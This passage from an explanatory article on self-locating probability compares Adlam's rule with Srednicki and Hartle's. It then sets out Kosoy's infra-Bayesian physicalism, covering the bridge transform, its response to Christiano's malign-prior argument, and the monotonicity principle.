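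Adlam favors assigning probabilities to worlds first and then dividing each world's probability among its places. This gives heads a probability of 10% whatever a and d are. It also means that purely self-locating information never changes the agent's beliefs about which world is real, so Adlam rejects its use in testing theories, while Srednicki and Hartle do use it to test them. In their example of red and blue cycles, Adlam's rule would leave only one reason to prefer the all-red theory after seeing red, which is the tiny difference in the chance that someone sees red.

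That may be sensible caution for a scientist assessing multiverse theories. But an agent that has to learn which world it is in faces the same problem that Neal's rule creates in a large universe, because no observation could ever count against the All-a-Carte world.

### Which computations does the world run?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy published in 2021, removes the rule that connects a world model to one agent's inputs. "Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. Each hypothesis describes how the physical world is related to the outputs of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which facts about computations the physical world reflects.

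Roughly, a world counts as running a program if its physical state could not have been the same had the program's output been different. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when program P outputs 1. The lamp's state depends on P's output, so this world counts as running P. If the lamp would be on whatever P outputs, its state is no evidence that the world runs P.

The agent knows its own source code, so it can ask which inputs a world runs that code on. A hypothesis then doesn't have to single out a number n or a sensor to locate the agent. Kosoy sees this as a defense against the simulators in Christiano's argument about malign priors. In that argument, the simulators have an advantage because they offer a shorter description of the agent's point of view.

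The approach also gives a new reason to exclude the All-a-Carte world. That world's string would be the same even if the agent's program gave different outputs, so printing the agent's record doesn't count as running the agent. A world that runs every program on every input is harder to exclude, because it does run the agent on the inputs the agent has received.

Doing without a location prior in this way restricts what the agent can value. Its loss function depends on which computations run, and running more of them can never count as worse. So it can't prefer that a computation not run, even if the computation amounts to someone's suffering. Kosoy calls this restriction the monotonicity principle, and it is hard to reconcile with ordinary human values.

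Identical copies don't have to share any weight, because a program's output is the same fact however many machines compute it. Once two copies receive different inputs, the world runs the program on both inputs, and the theory assigns no probability to being one copy rather than the other. If an action helps one copy and harms the other, the loss function has to specify how much each outcome matters. This replaces the agent's prior on location with a choice about values, much like Adlam's caring measure.
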